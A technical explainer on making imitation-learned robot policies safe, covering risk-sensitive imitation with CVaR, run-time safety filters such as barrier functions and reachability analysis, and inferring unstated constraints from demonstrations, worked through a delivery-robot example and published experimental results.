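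The learner tries to match the demonstrator's whole distribution of total reward. The mismatch is the average distance outcomes would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If that distance is at most ε, the averages differ by at most ε and the CVaRs by at most ε/α, for every α. The policy chooses its action from its current situation, the time step and the reward it has collected so far, rounded to a grid to save memory. On the two ramps, this clone would take the second ramp slowly if it had already jolted the parcel, because its collected reward would reflect the jolt.

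The simplest version, RS-BC, estimates each action's probability by counting how often demonstrators took it at the same point with the same running total. A second version, RS-KT, also uses a model of the environment and provably needs far fewer demonstrations. Both assume a small number of situations and a known reward, though a variant of RS-KT does not need a known reward. Lazzati and Metelli compare them mainly with standard imitation algorithms, so the 2018 experiments remain the direct comparison of RAIL with risk-sensitive GAIL.

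### Copying a reckless tail

A closer match to the demonstrators is an improvement only if the designers want the demonstrators' attitude to risk. The delivery demonstrators crossed in 90% of runs, and the average loss over their worst 5% of runs (the CVaR) is 46.6 when the discarded collisions are put back at their true rate. A policy that crosses in a share q of its runs has a CVaR of 12 + 38.4q for q up to about 0.97, so the limit in risk-sensitive GAIL allows q up to 0.9. Since every crossing lowers the average loss, the learner crosses as often as the limit allows, which is as often as the demonstrators did.

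The unknown loss makes this worse, because risk-sensitive GAIL must also guard against losses that heavily penalized the detour, and a learner that always went round would do badly under them. Matching the whole distribution would reproduce the reckless runs even more closely. RAIL depends less on the expert's tail, but its imitation term still pulls the learner toward crossing. Lacotte and colleagues list as future work a learner that is deliberately more cautious than its expert.

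### Inferring attitudes to risk

Designers could keep demonstrators' goals and change only the risk tolerance if they could infer the two separately. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) infers both from behaviour. CVaR, like many related measures, equals an ordinary average under distorted probabilities. CVaR at 5% uses the most pessimistic distortion that multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 20. For the strip, it treats the 2% chance of a collision as 40%, and 0.4 × 108 + 0.6 × 8 is again 48. The paper's method uses this equivalence to infer the set of distorted probabilities that best explains a person's choices, along with the person's weights on features such as distance and jerky acceleration.

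The method was tested on ten people in a driving simulator, who each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, sped up, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. The drivers were not told these odds. The method learned from one minute of each person's driving and predicted the next minute.

The method predicted the gap between the cars more accurately than a model that assumes people care only about averages, with improvements ranging from 2.6% to 22% across ten people. The largest improvement was for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back and drove as if the chance of braking were between 50% and 85%. The smallest was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and showed no sign of caution. The method did worse than the simpler model at some moments when the cars were far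 apart, because it predicted that the cautious driver would brake earlier than they did.

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a similar inference for simulated agents in a grid world and in a ride-sharing task with parameters learned from real data.

If a collision is as bad as 100 extra steps, a crossing shows only that the delivery robot's demonstrator acted as if the chance of a collision were below 4%. A demonstrator who correctly judged the chance to be 2% would cross, but so would one who feared a 10% chance and thought a collision was only as bad as 30 extra steps. As with speed and paving, recordings of one choice aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, had a varied minute of driving from each person, and they chose the features in advance.

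### Uncertainty about the goal

Brown and colleagues apply CVaR to a different uncertainty. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), starts with many candidate rewards, each weighted by how well it explains the demonstrations. It then looks for the policy that maximises:

**w · (average performance over the candidates) + (1 − w) · (average performance over the worst candidates)**

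Performance under each candidate reward function is already an average over runs. The designers choose w between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the method plans for the average reward, and lowering w gives more weight to candidates under which the policy does badly. For small problems, a linear program finds the best policy exactly. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous situations and actions.

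Suppose the designers think there is a 90% chance that a collision is as bad as 100 steps and a 10% chance that it is as bad as 1,000. Crossing then has an average loss of 10 under the first candidate and 28 under the second. Its average loss over both is 11.8, just below the 12 for going round, so at w = 1 the robot crosses. Over the worst 10% of candidates, crossing has a loss of 28, so the robot goes round for any w below about 0.99. BROIL protects against being wrong about the goal, not against bad luck on a particular run. If the designers were certain that a collision is as bad as 100 steps, there would be only one candidate, and the robot would cross whatever the value of w.

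Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a small grid of red and white cells, using 2,000 sampled rewards and one demonstration that visited only white cells. The learner had to plan from a corner that the demonstrator never visited. When BROIL measured performance relative to the demonstrator and gave little weight to the average, the policy avoided red cells. When it measured absolute performance, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. So a cautious setting alone does not keep a learner out of cells its demonstrator avoided. Unlike risk-sensitive GAIL, BROIL doesn't try to match the demonstrator's tolerance for risk, and it can be safer than the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee safety.

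### A tail that nobody recorded

All the calculations for crossing have used the true 2% chance of a collision. The recordings contain no collisions, so in them every crossing has a loss of 8 and every detour a loss of 12. Crossing looks better on average and in the tail, and no value of λ makes the robot take the detour. CVaR can't fix this because it only reweights outcomes, and a probability of zero multiplied by 20 is still zero.

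Even complete records may miss rare losses. If the firm recorded 100 crossings and kept every record, there would be a 13% chance of seeing no collision, in which case the estimated CVaR would be 8. One collision would raise the estimate to 28, two to 48 and three to 68, and each of these outcomes has a probability between 18% and 27%. RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL avoid part of the problem by running the policy during training, but this requires either real collisions or a simulator that produces them at the right rate.

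Designers can instead assume a limit on how far conditions will differ from the demonstrations. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) does this for a drone that learns from flights in ideal conditions and must then avoid stated unsafe regions in uncertain ones. The method trains the drone for the worst distribution of positions within a set distance of each recorded point. The expert never flew through those positions, so the method extrapolates the expert's actions there from the recorded actions and their rates of change. A separate controller counteracts disturbances during flight, and its theoretical guarantee motivates the choice of distance. The training objective also includes a CVaR-based penalty for the unsafe regions.

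This approach requires a good model of the drone in ideal conditions and an expert whose actions vary smoothly enough to extrapolate. The hard part becomes choosing the distance, since the calculation does not cover gusts stronger than the designers allowed for. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan tested the approach only in simulation.

### A price or a ban

Even with a perfect estimate of the tail, a risk measure only adds a penalty for danger, and the robot will accept that penalty when the alternative has a higher score. With α = 5% and λ = 0.1, crossing scores 14.8 and the 12-step detour 13.2, so the robot takes the detour. If roadworks lengthen the detour to 14 steps, its score rises to 15.4 and the robot crosses, although the designers' rule forbids crossing however long the detour is. The objective also penalizes collisions rather than entries, so a robot that could enter the strip with no chance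 of a collision would receive no penalty for breaking the rule.

A limit on CVaR comes closer to a stated constraint but still permits violations. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) gives the standard result. If a safety margin is negative in a violation, and its average over the worst fraction α of runs is above zero, then the chance of a violation is at most α. Suppose the robot gets half a metre into the strip in 1% of runs and stays at least half a metre clear in the rest. The worst 5% of runs then average a margin of at least 0.3 metres, so the policy meets the limit at α = 5% but still breaks the rule in 1% of runs. The limit rules out violations only as α approaches zero.

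Risk measures are more useful for dangers that the stated constraint doesn't mention. Suppose the designers delete the strip from the robot's map, and two permitted routes remain. One takes 12 steps with no danger. The other takes 11 steps through a loading yard, with a 0.5% chance of a 100-step collision. The yard has the lower average loss, 11.5 against 12, so a planner that minimizes average loss takes it. But the yard's CVaR at 5% is 21, against 12 for the safe route, so the robot avoids the yard without a rule against it once λ exceeds about 0.056.

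## Safety filters that correct a learned policy at run time

However long a policy trains under a penalty or a risk limit, it usually keeps some chance of breaking the rule. A safety filter leaves the policy as it is and checks each action before the robot carries it out:

1. The base policy, meaning the learned policy underneath the filter, proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to work out whether that action would lead to a violation, either at once or later.
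3. If it wouldn't, the robot executes the action unchanged.
4. If it would, the robot executes the nearest action that passes the check or, in some designs, a fixed safe manoeuvre such as full braking.

The filter's check depends on the stated constraint and the robot's physics, not on the demonstrations, so engineers can apply the same filter to a careful policy, a reckless one, or a person's joystick commands.

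### One step in front of a wall

Suppose the delivery robot is 1.2 m from a wall and moving toward it at 2 m/s. It can brake at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s. From 2 m/s it needs 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.0 m to stop, so it has 0.2 m to spare. The policy now asks for an acceleration of 1 m/s². The filter works out where that would leave the robot 0.1 s later:

- **Distance travelled:** 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 0.205 m
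- **Gap to the wall:** 1.2 − 0.205 = 0.995 m
- **Speed:** 2.1 m/s
- **Stopping distance:** 2.1² / (2 × 2) = 1.1025 m

The robot would need about 11 cm more room to stop than it has, so it would hit the wall even if it braked fully from then on. A filter that checked only for collisions would miss this, because the wall would still be almost a metre away.

For any acceleration a, the distance to spare after the step is −0.105a − 0.0025a². This is zero at a = 0 and negative for every positive a, so the nearest action that passes the check is 0. The robot holds its speed for one step, after which its gap and stopping distance are both 1.0 m. Only full braking then passes the check, and the robot stops a second later just touching the wall, so a real design would add a buffer.

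### Barrier functions, backup plans and reachable tubes

A control barrier function is a score h for each situation x. It is zero or more in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones. The filter limits how fast the score may fall:

**minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² over actions u, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α h(x)**

Here u_policy is the policy's request, ḣ is the rate at which the score would change under action u, and α is a positive constant. The constraint allows the score to fall quickly while it is high but not at all once it reaches zero, so a robot that starts in a safe situation stays in one. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact formula for the answer, which exists when there is only one constraint and avoids running an optimiser at every step. If the request satisfies the constraint, the filter passes it on. Otherwise it adds the smallest correction needed to satisfy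 it, in the direction that raises the score.

They also give a version for machines that decide in steps, h(next situation) ≥ ρ · h(current situation), with ρ between 0 and 1. For the robot and the wall, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, so h starts at 0.2 m.

| ρ | Least distance to spare after the step | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 0 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 0.1 m | −0.98 m/s² |
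| 1 | 0.2 m | −2 m/s² |

With ρ = 0 this is the check from the worked step. A higher ρ makes the robot brake sooner, and at ρ = 1 it stops the full 0.2 m from the wall.

Choosing h is hard because a control barrier function must, by definition, leave at least one acceptable action in every safe situation. The gap minus the stopping distance meets this condition because full braking leaves it unchanged. The gap alone does not, and a filter with ρ = 0 that used it as h would first reject the policy's acceleration when the robot was 7.5 cm from the wall and moving at 2.5 m/s, too late for braking to prevent a collision.

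A predictive filter avoids the need for such a score by keeping a backup plan. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, check a motion made of two parts:

**checked motion = intended motion from time 0 to t_I, then a failsafe stop from t_I to t_F**

If the whole motion passes, the robot executes the intended part. If it doesn't, the robot executes the stop from the last motion that did pass. Every step therefore comes with a verified stop, so if one step is safe, the next is too. In front of the wall, accelerating for 0.1 s and then braking fails the check, so the robot uses its last verified stop, braking at 2 m/s². Other predictive filters use an optimiser to find the safe action closest to the request.

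Reachability analysis starts from the failure set, the situations in which the constraint is already broken, and computes which other situations lead there inevitably. It uses the value V that *ShieldVLA* estimates during training, which is negative wherever even the best actions can't prevent a breach. Designers can compute it one step at a time from the margin ℓ:

**V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(f(s, a)) }**

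The function f gives the next situation. The situations with negative V form the backward reachable tube. In the wall example, the failure set is every situation with a negative gap, and V is the gap minus the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, the tube covers every position within 1 m of the wall. Inverse constraint learning tends to recover this tube rather than the failure set, since careful demonstrators avoid both.

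*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a common switching rule with this value. The policy stays in control while V at the predicted next situation is above a small threshold. Otherwise the robot takes the action that raises V most. With a threshold of zero, the robot at the wall would brake fully for four steps, down to 1.2 m/s, and then return control to the policy, which would still accelerate. The rule is simple, but its response is more abrupt than holding speed for one more step.

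### What the guarantee assumes

A filter's guarantee holds for the robot only as far as the filter's model is accurate. Among other things, the guarantee depends on the modeled dynamics being correct. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1.5 m/s², it already needs 1.33 m to stop. The filter would still allow the robot to hold its speed, and the robot would hit the wall at 1 m/s.

The length of the robot's time step also matters, because the barrier condition with ḣ applies to a machine that can adjust continuously. Yang and colleagues prove that the error from deciding in steps becomes negligible as the steps get shorter, provided that α times the step length is at most 1. For the robot, α can therefore be at most 10. At α = 10 the continuous condition gives the same limit of 0 m/s², but at α = 20 it would allow the policy's request.

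Perception errors must also stay within a known limit. If the wall is 10 cm closer than the sensor indicates, the robot hits it at about 0.6 m/s. Römer and colleagues include such errors in the check. They assume limits on measurement error, sensor delay, the robot's tracking error and how fast people can move, then compute every place the robot and the person could be within those limits. If the two regions can't meet while the robot is moving, the robot can't run into the person. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who moves faster than the assumed limit.

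The designers must also be able to write the constraint in terms of quantities the robot measures. Römer and colleagues do this for contact with people by limiting the robot's kinetic energy. A gripper taking a block from a hand may carry up to 0.265 joules if the hand can move away, but only 0.014 joules if the hand could be trapped. For a fork near a face, the limit is 0.001 joules, based on the eye. A rule like "never enter the strip" is easy to express if the robot has a map, but there is no obvious formula for "don't spill anything".

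Finally, a safe action must always exist. The robot at the wall always has one because it can safely stand still. Standing still wouldn't be safe if a forklift were coming up behind it, and a car can't safely stop on a railway crossing. If the robot has no permitted route to the door, a filter can only make it wait, and people must decide whether to relax the rule.

*VLSA* adds a barrier-function filter to a vision-language-action model without retraining it, and the filter depends heavily on perception. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to identify the one obstacle most likely to get in the way. A detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points, and the software fits an ellipsoid around them. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and the barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids.

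The developers prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system identifies it correctly and both ellipsoids fully enclose their objects. They tested the filter in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 runs with obstacles near the target or along the path. When the arm could both move and rotate its gripper, only 68.9% of runs with the filter were collision-free, compared with 17.1% without it.

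The developers trace the remaining collisions to misidentified or poorly located obstacles, and to parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. Their processing also undermines the proof, because it discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray readings, so the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole object. The filter's mathematics may be sound, but the whole system falls far short of enforcing a hard constraint.

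### Stalls and circles

A filter that enforces its safety constraint perfectly can still prevent the robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is behind a round post, and the base controller always requests motion straight toward the goal. If the robot meets the post head-on, the request points directly into the post. The safe motion nearest to that request is no motion, so the robot stops.

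Whether the robot stays there depends on the base controller. If the controller corrects sideways and forward errors equally strongly, a slight nudge off the centre line sends the robot around the obstacle. If it corrects sideways errors more than four times as strongly, it keeps pulling the robot back to the centre line, so any robot that arrives near the middle gets stuck. A policy cloned from demonstrators who all kept close to one track could well behave like the second controller.

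A safety filter can make a system stop before it reaches its goal, at a point control theorists call an undesired equilibrium. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, note that filtering can also trap the system in an endless loop or make it move away without limit, even when the unfiltered controller would reach the goal from any starting point.

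They tune the controller and the filter together to reduce the problem. Their algorithm simulates filtered runs from 512 starting points at a time and adjusts the controller's strength in each direction, the barrier constant α, and the weights that define the "nearest" safe action. It penalises runs that stay far from the goal. The unfiltered controller can still reach the goal after every adjustment.

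| Simulated layout | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Robot inside a disc | 2 undesired equilibria, 1 of which traps robots | none observed |
| One round obstacle | 1, which traps robots | 1, which doesn't |
| Five oval obstacles in a box | 4, of which 3 trap robots | some remain, but none traps robots |

After tuning, every simulated run reached its goal, but a linear controller always leaves at least one stall point on a round obstacle. Robots on one side of a dividing line pass to the left, robots on the other side pass to the right, and a robot exactly on the line stalls. Tuning can only ensure that a small disturbance frees the robot.

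All these robots were points that moved in a plane exactly as commanded, under a linear controller. A neural network that steers from camera images is much harder to tune this way, but designers can still adjust the filter's settings without access to the policy. Tuning can't help when an obstacle blocks the whole corridor, as the strip does.

### Pushed off the demonstrated path

A safety filter can also cause distribution shift in an imitated policy. The policy has learned what to do in the situations its demonstrators visited, and each correction may move it somewhere they never went. Römer and colleagues point out that demonstrators generally record without a safety filter running, so the data doesn't show how to continue after a correction.

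On SafeLIBERO, the filter raised the success rate on three of the four groups of tasks, because the unfiltered model often knocked objects over and then couldn't reach its target behind them. But on the group with the longest tasks, again with the full range of motion, it reduced success from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* reports that the filter drove the arm into unfamiliar positions, such as heights that are rare in the training data, where the model behaved erratically and didn't return to familiar positions.

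| SafeLIBERO, arm free to move and rotate | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without a collision | 17.1% | 68.9% |
| Runs that completed the task | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| The same, longest tasks only | 54.3% | 46.3% |

A run could complete its task and still include a collision, and the two published averages don't show how often this happened. Based on those averages, anywhere from 36% to 68% of filtered runs could have completed the task without a collision.

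Römer and colleagues tried to avoid the shift altogether. Their method, path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), never moves the robot off its intended path. It can only slow the robot down or stop it. They built it for diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by refining random noise in steps. It works as follows:

1. The policy looks at the camera images and the robot's joint angles and produces a sequence of actions.
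2. A planner turns the sequence into one smooth path and computes the fastest way to follow it within the robot's limits.
3. At a rate of up to 1,000 times a second, the filter checks the next stretch of the path followed by a stop on the same path.
4. If the check fails, the robot brakes along the path, and continues when the way is clear.

The policy does not receive the robot's speed, so slowing or stopping does not give it unfamiliar inputs. The method requires this because a policy that received the speed might not choose suitable actions after the robot stopped.

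The PACS experiments used a real robot arm, with 50 demonstrations and 30 runs per task. In the first task, the arm sorted blocks while a person took other blocks from the same table, and any contact with the moving arm counted as a violation. In the second, a handover, it took blocks from a person's hand. In the third, it fed a printed face with a fork. The handover experiments also included SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model.

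| Task | Success without filter | Success with PACS | Success with no violation, without filter | Success with no violation, with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 77% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Handover | 100% | 97% | 0% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Feeding | 63% | 63% | 0% | 63% |

Every unfiltered run broke a limit at some point, and the policies were in violation 56% of the time on average. The filtered runs had no violations. The differences in success were only one run out of 30, so the filter had almost no effect on success.

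On the sorting task, a barrier-function filter, which steers the arm away from the person, succeeded in 43% of runs, compared with 80% for PACS. In the recorded paths, the filter pushed the arm into places where the policy struggled to recover. When the policy did recover, it took several seconds.

The gap was wider in simulation, where a ball moved around the table during three standard tasks. PACS succeeded in 69% to 72% of runs, depending on the contact rule, and the barrier-function filter in 4%. With the filter switched off, the same system succeeded in 70%, so the braking did not reduce success here either. But a standard controller without any filter succeeded in 91%. Römer and colleagues attribute most of the difference to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint angles, a step their filter requires.

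The barrier function in *VLSA* raised the average success rate, so barrier functions do not always ruin an imitated policy. The obstacles there stood still, and the unfiltered model kept hitting them. The hazards in the PACS tests moved, and waiting was usually enough. PACS would do badly with hazards that don't move. A delivery robot that can only brake along its path would stop at the edge of the strip and stay there. Römer and colleagues leave static obstacles to future work and suggest replanning the path during the run.

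### Hazards that have no formula

Reachability analysis normally requires a precise description of the situation and the physics, which nobody has for an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues replace both with learned parts. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers and predicts how each action changes the list. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on these labels and the compressed images gives the margin ℓ. Reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions then estimates V and the safest action, so the robot doesn't need to cause more spills while the filter trains.

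The first test of this method used a simulated car with one obstacle, where the right answer can be computed exactly. The car started from 250 positions from which it could still avoid the obstacle. The filter that worked from images kept the car safe for 240 of these starting positions, and a similar filter that knew the car's exact position did so for 246. When the world model was trained without any right turns, the filter judged a collision unavoidable from positions where only a right turn could prevent it. That error is on the cautious side, but a gap in the data could also make the filter miss a danger.

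In a second simulation, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. The experiment compared the filter with a CMDP-based filter that estimates the risk of a violation and rejects actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. Each filter was tested in 50 runs.

| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked a block over | Did neither |
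|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability in the world model | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk-based filter was very sensitive to its threshold. Halving the threshold made the robot give up on most runs and prevented few accidents. The reachability filter did best, though one run in five still failed.

In one test, Nakamura and colleagues trained two diffusion policies to pick up an open bag of Skittles with a real robot arm, using 100 demonstrations for each. For the strong policy, the demonstrators held the bag by the middle. For the weak policy, they lifted it by the closed end. This would normally tip the sweets out, but the opening was sealed from the inside during recording. These recordings therefore showed a risky method with no bad outcomes, like the delivery firm's recordings of crossings.

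They ran each policy 15 times with the same filter and 15 times without it, counting only runs in which the robot grasped the bag. The weak policy spilled in 11 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The strong policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't make it spill more. The weak policy's trials measured spills but not whether it still lifted the bag, so they don't show whether the filter made it worse at lifting the bag.

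The filter also handled bags of other colours and a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer and hold sweets of different weights. With one of them, it intervened too late. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model could not predict that they would move differently. They say the filter currently lacks formal assurances because errors in the world model, the classifier and the estimate of V can add up.

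Training this filter requires recordings of failures. Its training data included 150 runs that spilled sweets, 150 that didn't, and 1,000 runs of random movement. The delivery firm discarded its runs that ended in a collision, so it couldn't train a filter like this to prevent collisions.

### Keeping the policy on familiar ground

Another approach is to avoid unfamiliar situations. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, define safety for a camera-guided policy as staying where the policy achieves its best success rate, which they call an execution guarantee. A position is in the safe region if the goal is visible from there and the policy's own vision network recognises the scene.

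To find the region, the method generates positions around the demonstrated paths, renders what the camera would see from each, and measures how closely each view resembles the demonstrations. When the arm reaches the edge of the region, a recovery controller makes the smallest change to the action that keeps the arm inside. The method needs neither a model of the dynamics nor retraining.

They tested two diffusion-based policies on a real arm that picked up sweets. The policies succeeded in 60% and 70% of 50 runs without the filter, and in 87% and 85% with it. They then changed the starting position, disturbed the arm during the run and added unfamiliar objects. Success fell to 42% and 45% without the filter, but only to 84% and 83% with it. A correction that brings the robot back toward the demonstrations can evidently help an imitated policy.

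The printed formulas need repair. The safety score is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't be negative, but the method needs negative scores outside the region. The inequality in the condition on the recovery action is reversed. The method also assumes that nothing absent from the demonstrations hides the goal, and it can be too cautious in tight spaces.

The larger problem for designers with a stated constraint is how the filter defines safety. Ninety of the delivery firm's 100 recordings cross the strip, so the scene there would be familiar to the policy. A filter based only on familiarity would keep the robot close to the demonstrated routes, including those that cross the strip. It could complement a filter that enforces the rule, but not replace it.

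In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, Tabbara and Sibai (2025) learn a barrier function from a fixed set of recordings whose situations are labelled safe or unsafe. A filter learned this way has its own distribution shift, because its corrections lead to situations that were not in its training data, where the barrier function's score may be wrong. The usual remedy is to run the filter, label the new situations and train again until nothing changes. This can be expensive, and it can be dangerous because the runs may be unsafe until the filter is good.

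Tabbara and Sibai's training loss makes the score positive in safe situations and negative in unsafe ones, and encourages it to satisfy the barrier condition along the recorded runs. Another term lowers the score of situations that random actions would lead to. Familiar safe situations therefore score higher than unfamiliar safe ones, and the filter favours places where its estimates are reliable. They tested the filter on two navigation tasks, one with images, and two simulated movement tasks with speed limits. They report that it kept the system safer and closer to the data than existing methods did, with little effect on task performance.

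They also describe an earlier method, in-distribution barrier functions, that learns only from safe runs. It trains a clone and treats any situation the clone would be unlikely to reach as unsafe. This is reasonable when the demonstrators were safe, but with the delivery recordings it would mark the strip as safe.

Tabbara and Sibai's method avoids this difficulty because the designers can use the map to label every position on the strip as unsafe, even though nobody in the recordings was hurt there. The two aims can still conflict. If all 100 demonstrators had crossed the strip, the forbidden route would be the only familiar one, and every permitted way forward would have a low score.

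### Filtering during training

Designers could also run the filter while the policy is learning, so that the policy adapts to it. Yang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles while a barrier-function filter corrected its actions. In some versions, they added a reward term that penalised the policy for proposing actions that broke the barrier condition or differed from what the filter allowed. They tested each policy in 1,000 random layouts.

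| Training | Success with the filter at run time | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither filter nor reward term | not tested | 51.4% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Yang and colleagues found that a policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than one that had never had a filter. The filter had corrected every mistake before it had consequences, so training did little to discourage mistakes. Adding the reward term fixed most of this because it penalized the policy for each correction. With the filter removed, training with both did only slightly better than training with the reward term alone, but the gap grew to 91.7% against 87.6% when they added random disturbances to the robot's motion.

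They also trained a humanoid robot with both parts and ran it without a filter, because noisy state estimates and limited computing power make a filter difficult to use on a humanoid. The robot walked around obstacles when commanded to walk into them. It also climbed 30 cm steps, on which it caught its feet when using a policy trained with neither part. They give no failure rate for these trials.

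For a hard constraint, the filter should stay on after training, since even the best policy failed in 7.3% of layouts without it. Training with the filter is meant to reduce how many corrections the policy needs afterwards. Fewer corrections also mean less distribution shift, because the filter pushes the policy into unfamiliar states less often.

The equivalent for imitation is to record demonstrations with the filter switched on. Nakamura and colleagues ran their filter while a person controlled the arm remotely. It stopped the person from jerking the bag up by its closed end, slowed side-to-side movements, and did not interfere with a grasp by the open end, but they didn't train a policy on those runs. For the delivery robot, such recordings would show people reaching the edge of the strip, being stopped, and turning back to take the other route. The original recordings contain no examples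 of that, and *VLSA* likewise recommends adding data for the places where filtering sends a robot. A policy trained on the new recordings would still need the filter, because copying only corrected actions was not enough in Cao and Borrelli's racing experiments.

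## Learning unstated constraints from demonstrations

Safety filters enforce limits that somebody wrote down, but designers leave many limits out, often because they seem too obvious to mention. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that shouldn't break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, which a human helper would already know. Inverse constraint learning tries to recover such limits from behaviour. If an action would have earned more reward but no demonstrator took it, it is probably forbidden.

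### Avoided although it would have paid

Suppose the delivery robot also serves a second door, and the designers forgot to say that it must keep off a flower bed. Three routes lead to the door: 8 steps across the bed, 12 steps along a path, and 20 steps by a back lane. All ten demonstrators took the path. The recordings at the strip suggested that about nine in ten demonstrators take a shortcut that saves four steps, so ten detours in a row would be extremely unlikely if the demonstrators were allowed to cross the bed.

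Maximum-likelihood constraint inference turns this into a calculation. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit the idea to a 2020 paper by Scobee and Sastry. The method uses the same exponential model of choice as goal inference, but here the reward is known and the unknown is the set of prohibitions C:

**P(recordings | C) = product over runs of exp(R(run)) / Z_C if every run obeys C, otherwise 0**

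R is the reward of a run, and Z_C is the sum of exp(R) over the routes that C allows. Each prohibition removes a term from Z_C, which makes the remaining routes more probable. The table uses the earlier estimate that each step lowers the reward by 0.55.

| Forbidden | Chance that one demonstrator takes the path | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 1 in 10 billion |
| The flower bed | 98.8% | 89% |
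| The flower bed and the back lane | 100% | 100% |

Forbidding the bed makes the recordings about nine billion times as probable. Also forbidding the lane raises their probability by a further 13%, although only about one demonstrator in 80 would have taken it if it were allowed. Under this formula, every prohibition that no demonstrator broke makes the recordings more probable, however weak the evidence for it. Methods are therefore designed to find the smallest set of prohibitions that explains the behaviour, usually by penalising the total amount forbidden.

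When demonstrators avoid a route, that is strong evidence that the route is forbidden only if it was tempting. If the flower bed were allowed, there would be a 1% chance that two demonstrators would both avoid it. About 380 demonstrators would all have to avoid the back lane to provide equally strong evidence that the lane is forbidden.

The calculation also requires the right reward. Suppose the demonstrators kept off the bed because soft soil clogs the wheels, but the reward counts only steps. The method would then wrongly infer that driving on the bed is forbidden, when the demonstrators only preferred to avoid it.

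### A planner against a constraint

Listing every route works only on small maps. Kim and colleagues replace the list with a game that alternates between two optimisation problems. The inner problem looks for the best policy under the current guess c at the constraint:

**inner: maximise J_R(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ J_c(demonstrators)**

The outer problem looks for the constraint that best separates the learner from the demonstrators, averaged over the learner's policies π_i from all rounds so far:

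**outer: choose c to maximise the average of J_c(π_i) − J_c(demonstrators)**

The inner problem is a CMDP, which the method solves using a Lagrangian weight with extra terms to damp oscillation. In the flower bed example, the learner starts with no constraint and drives across the bed every time. No demonstrator did, so the outer problem puts a cost on the bed. In the next round the learner takes the path, as the demonstrators did, so the outer problem has no difference left to penalize.

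Kim and colleagues prove that with enough rounds this yields a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrators, and whose true cost exceeds theirs by an amount that shrinks towards zero. The demonstrators don't have to be optimal, but the guarantee is relative to them, so if they were unsafe, the policy may be too.

The first tests used a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit or a line that it must not cross. The candidate constraints were linear functions of the robot's speed or position, and the learned limits converged to the true ones. With random noise in the demonstrators' actions, the method no longer recovered the limit exactly, but the learner still outperformed the demonstrators and was just as safe.

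### Several tasks, one constraint

A learner with some randomness in its policy occasionally visits every place it can reach. Forbidding each place the demonstrators never visited then slightly improves the outer problem's objective. As in the back-lane problem, but across the whole map, the learned constraints may forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do.

Demonstrations of other tasks help rule out constraints that forbid too much. If some demonstrators use the back lane to deliver to a shed there, a constraint that forbids the lane no longer fits the demonstrations. The multi-task version of the game looks for a single constraint that fits all the tasks, and gives each task its own policy and penalty weight.

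*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* proves that one penalty shared by all tasks may not exist, even with known rewards, so the separate weights matter. As with the 5% budget at the strip, a learner mixes two routes only if they have equal value. If a shortcut saves 4 steps on one delivery and 10 on another, the shared penalty would have to equal both 4 and 10 for the learner to mix routes on both deliveries.

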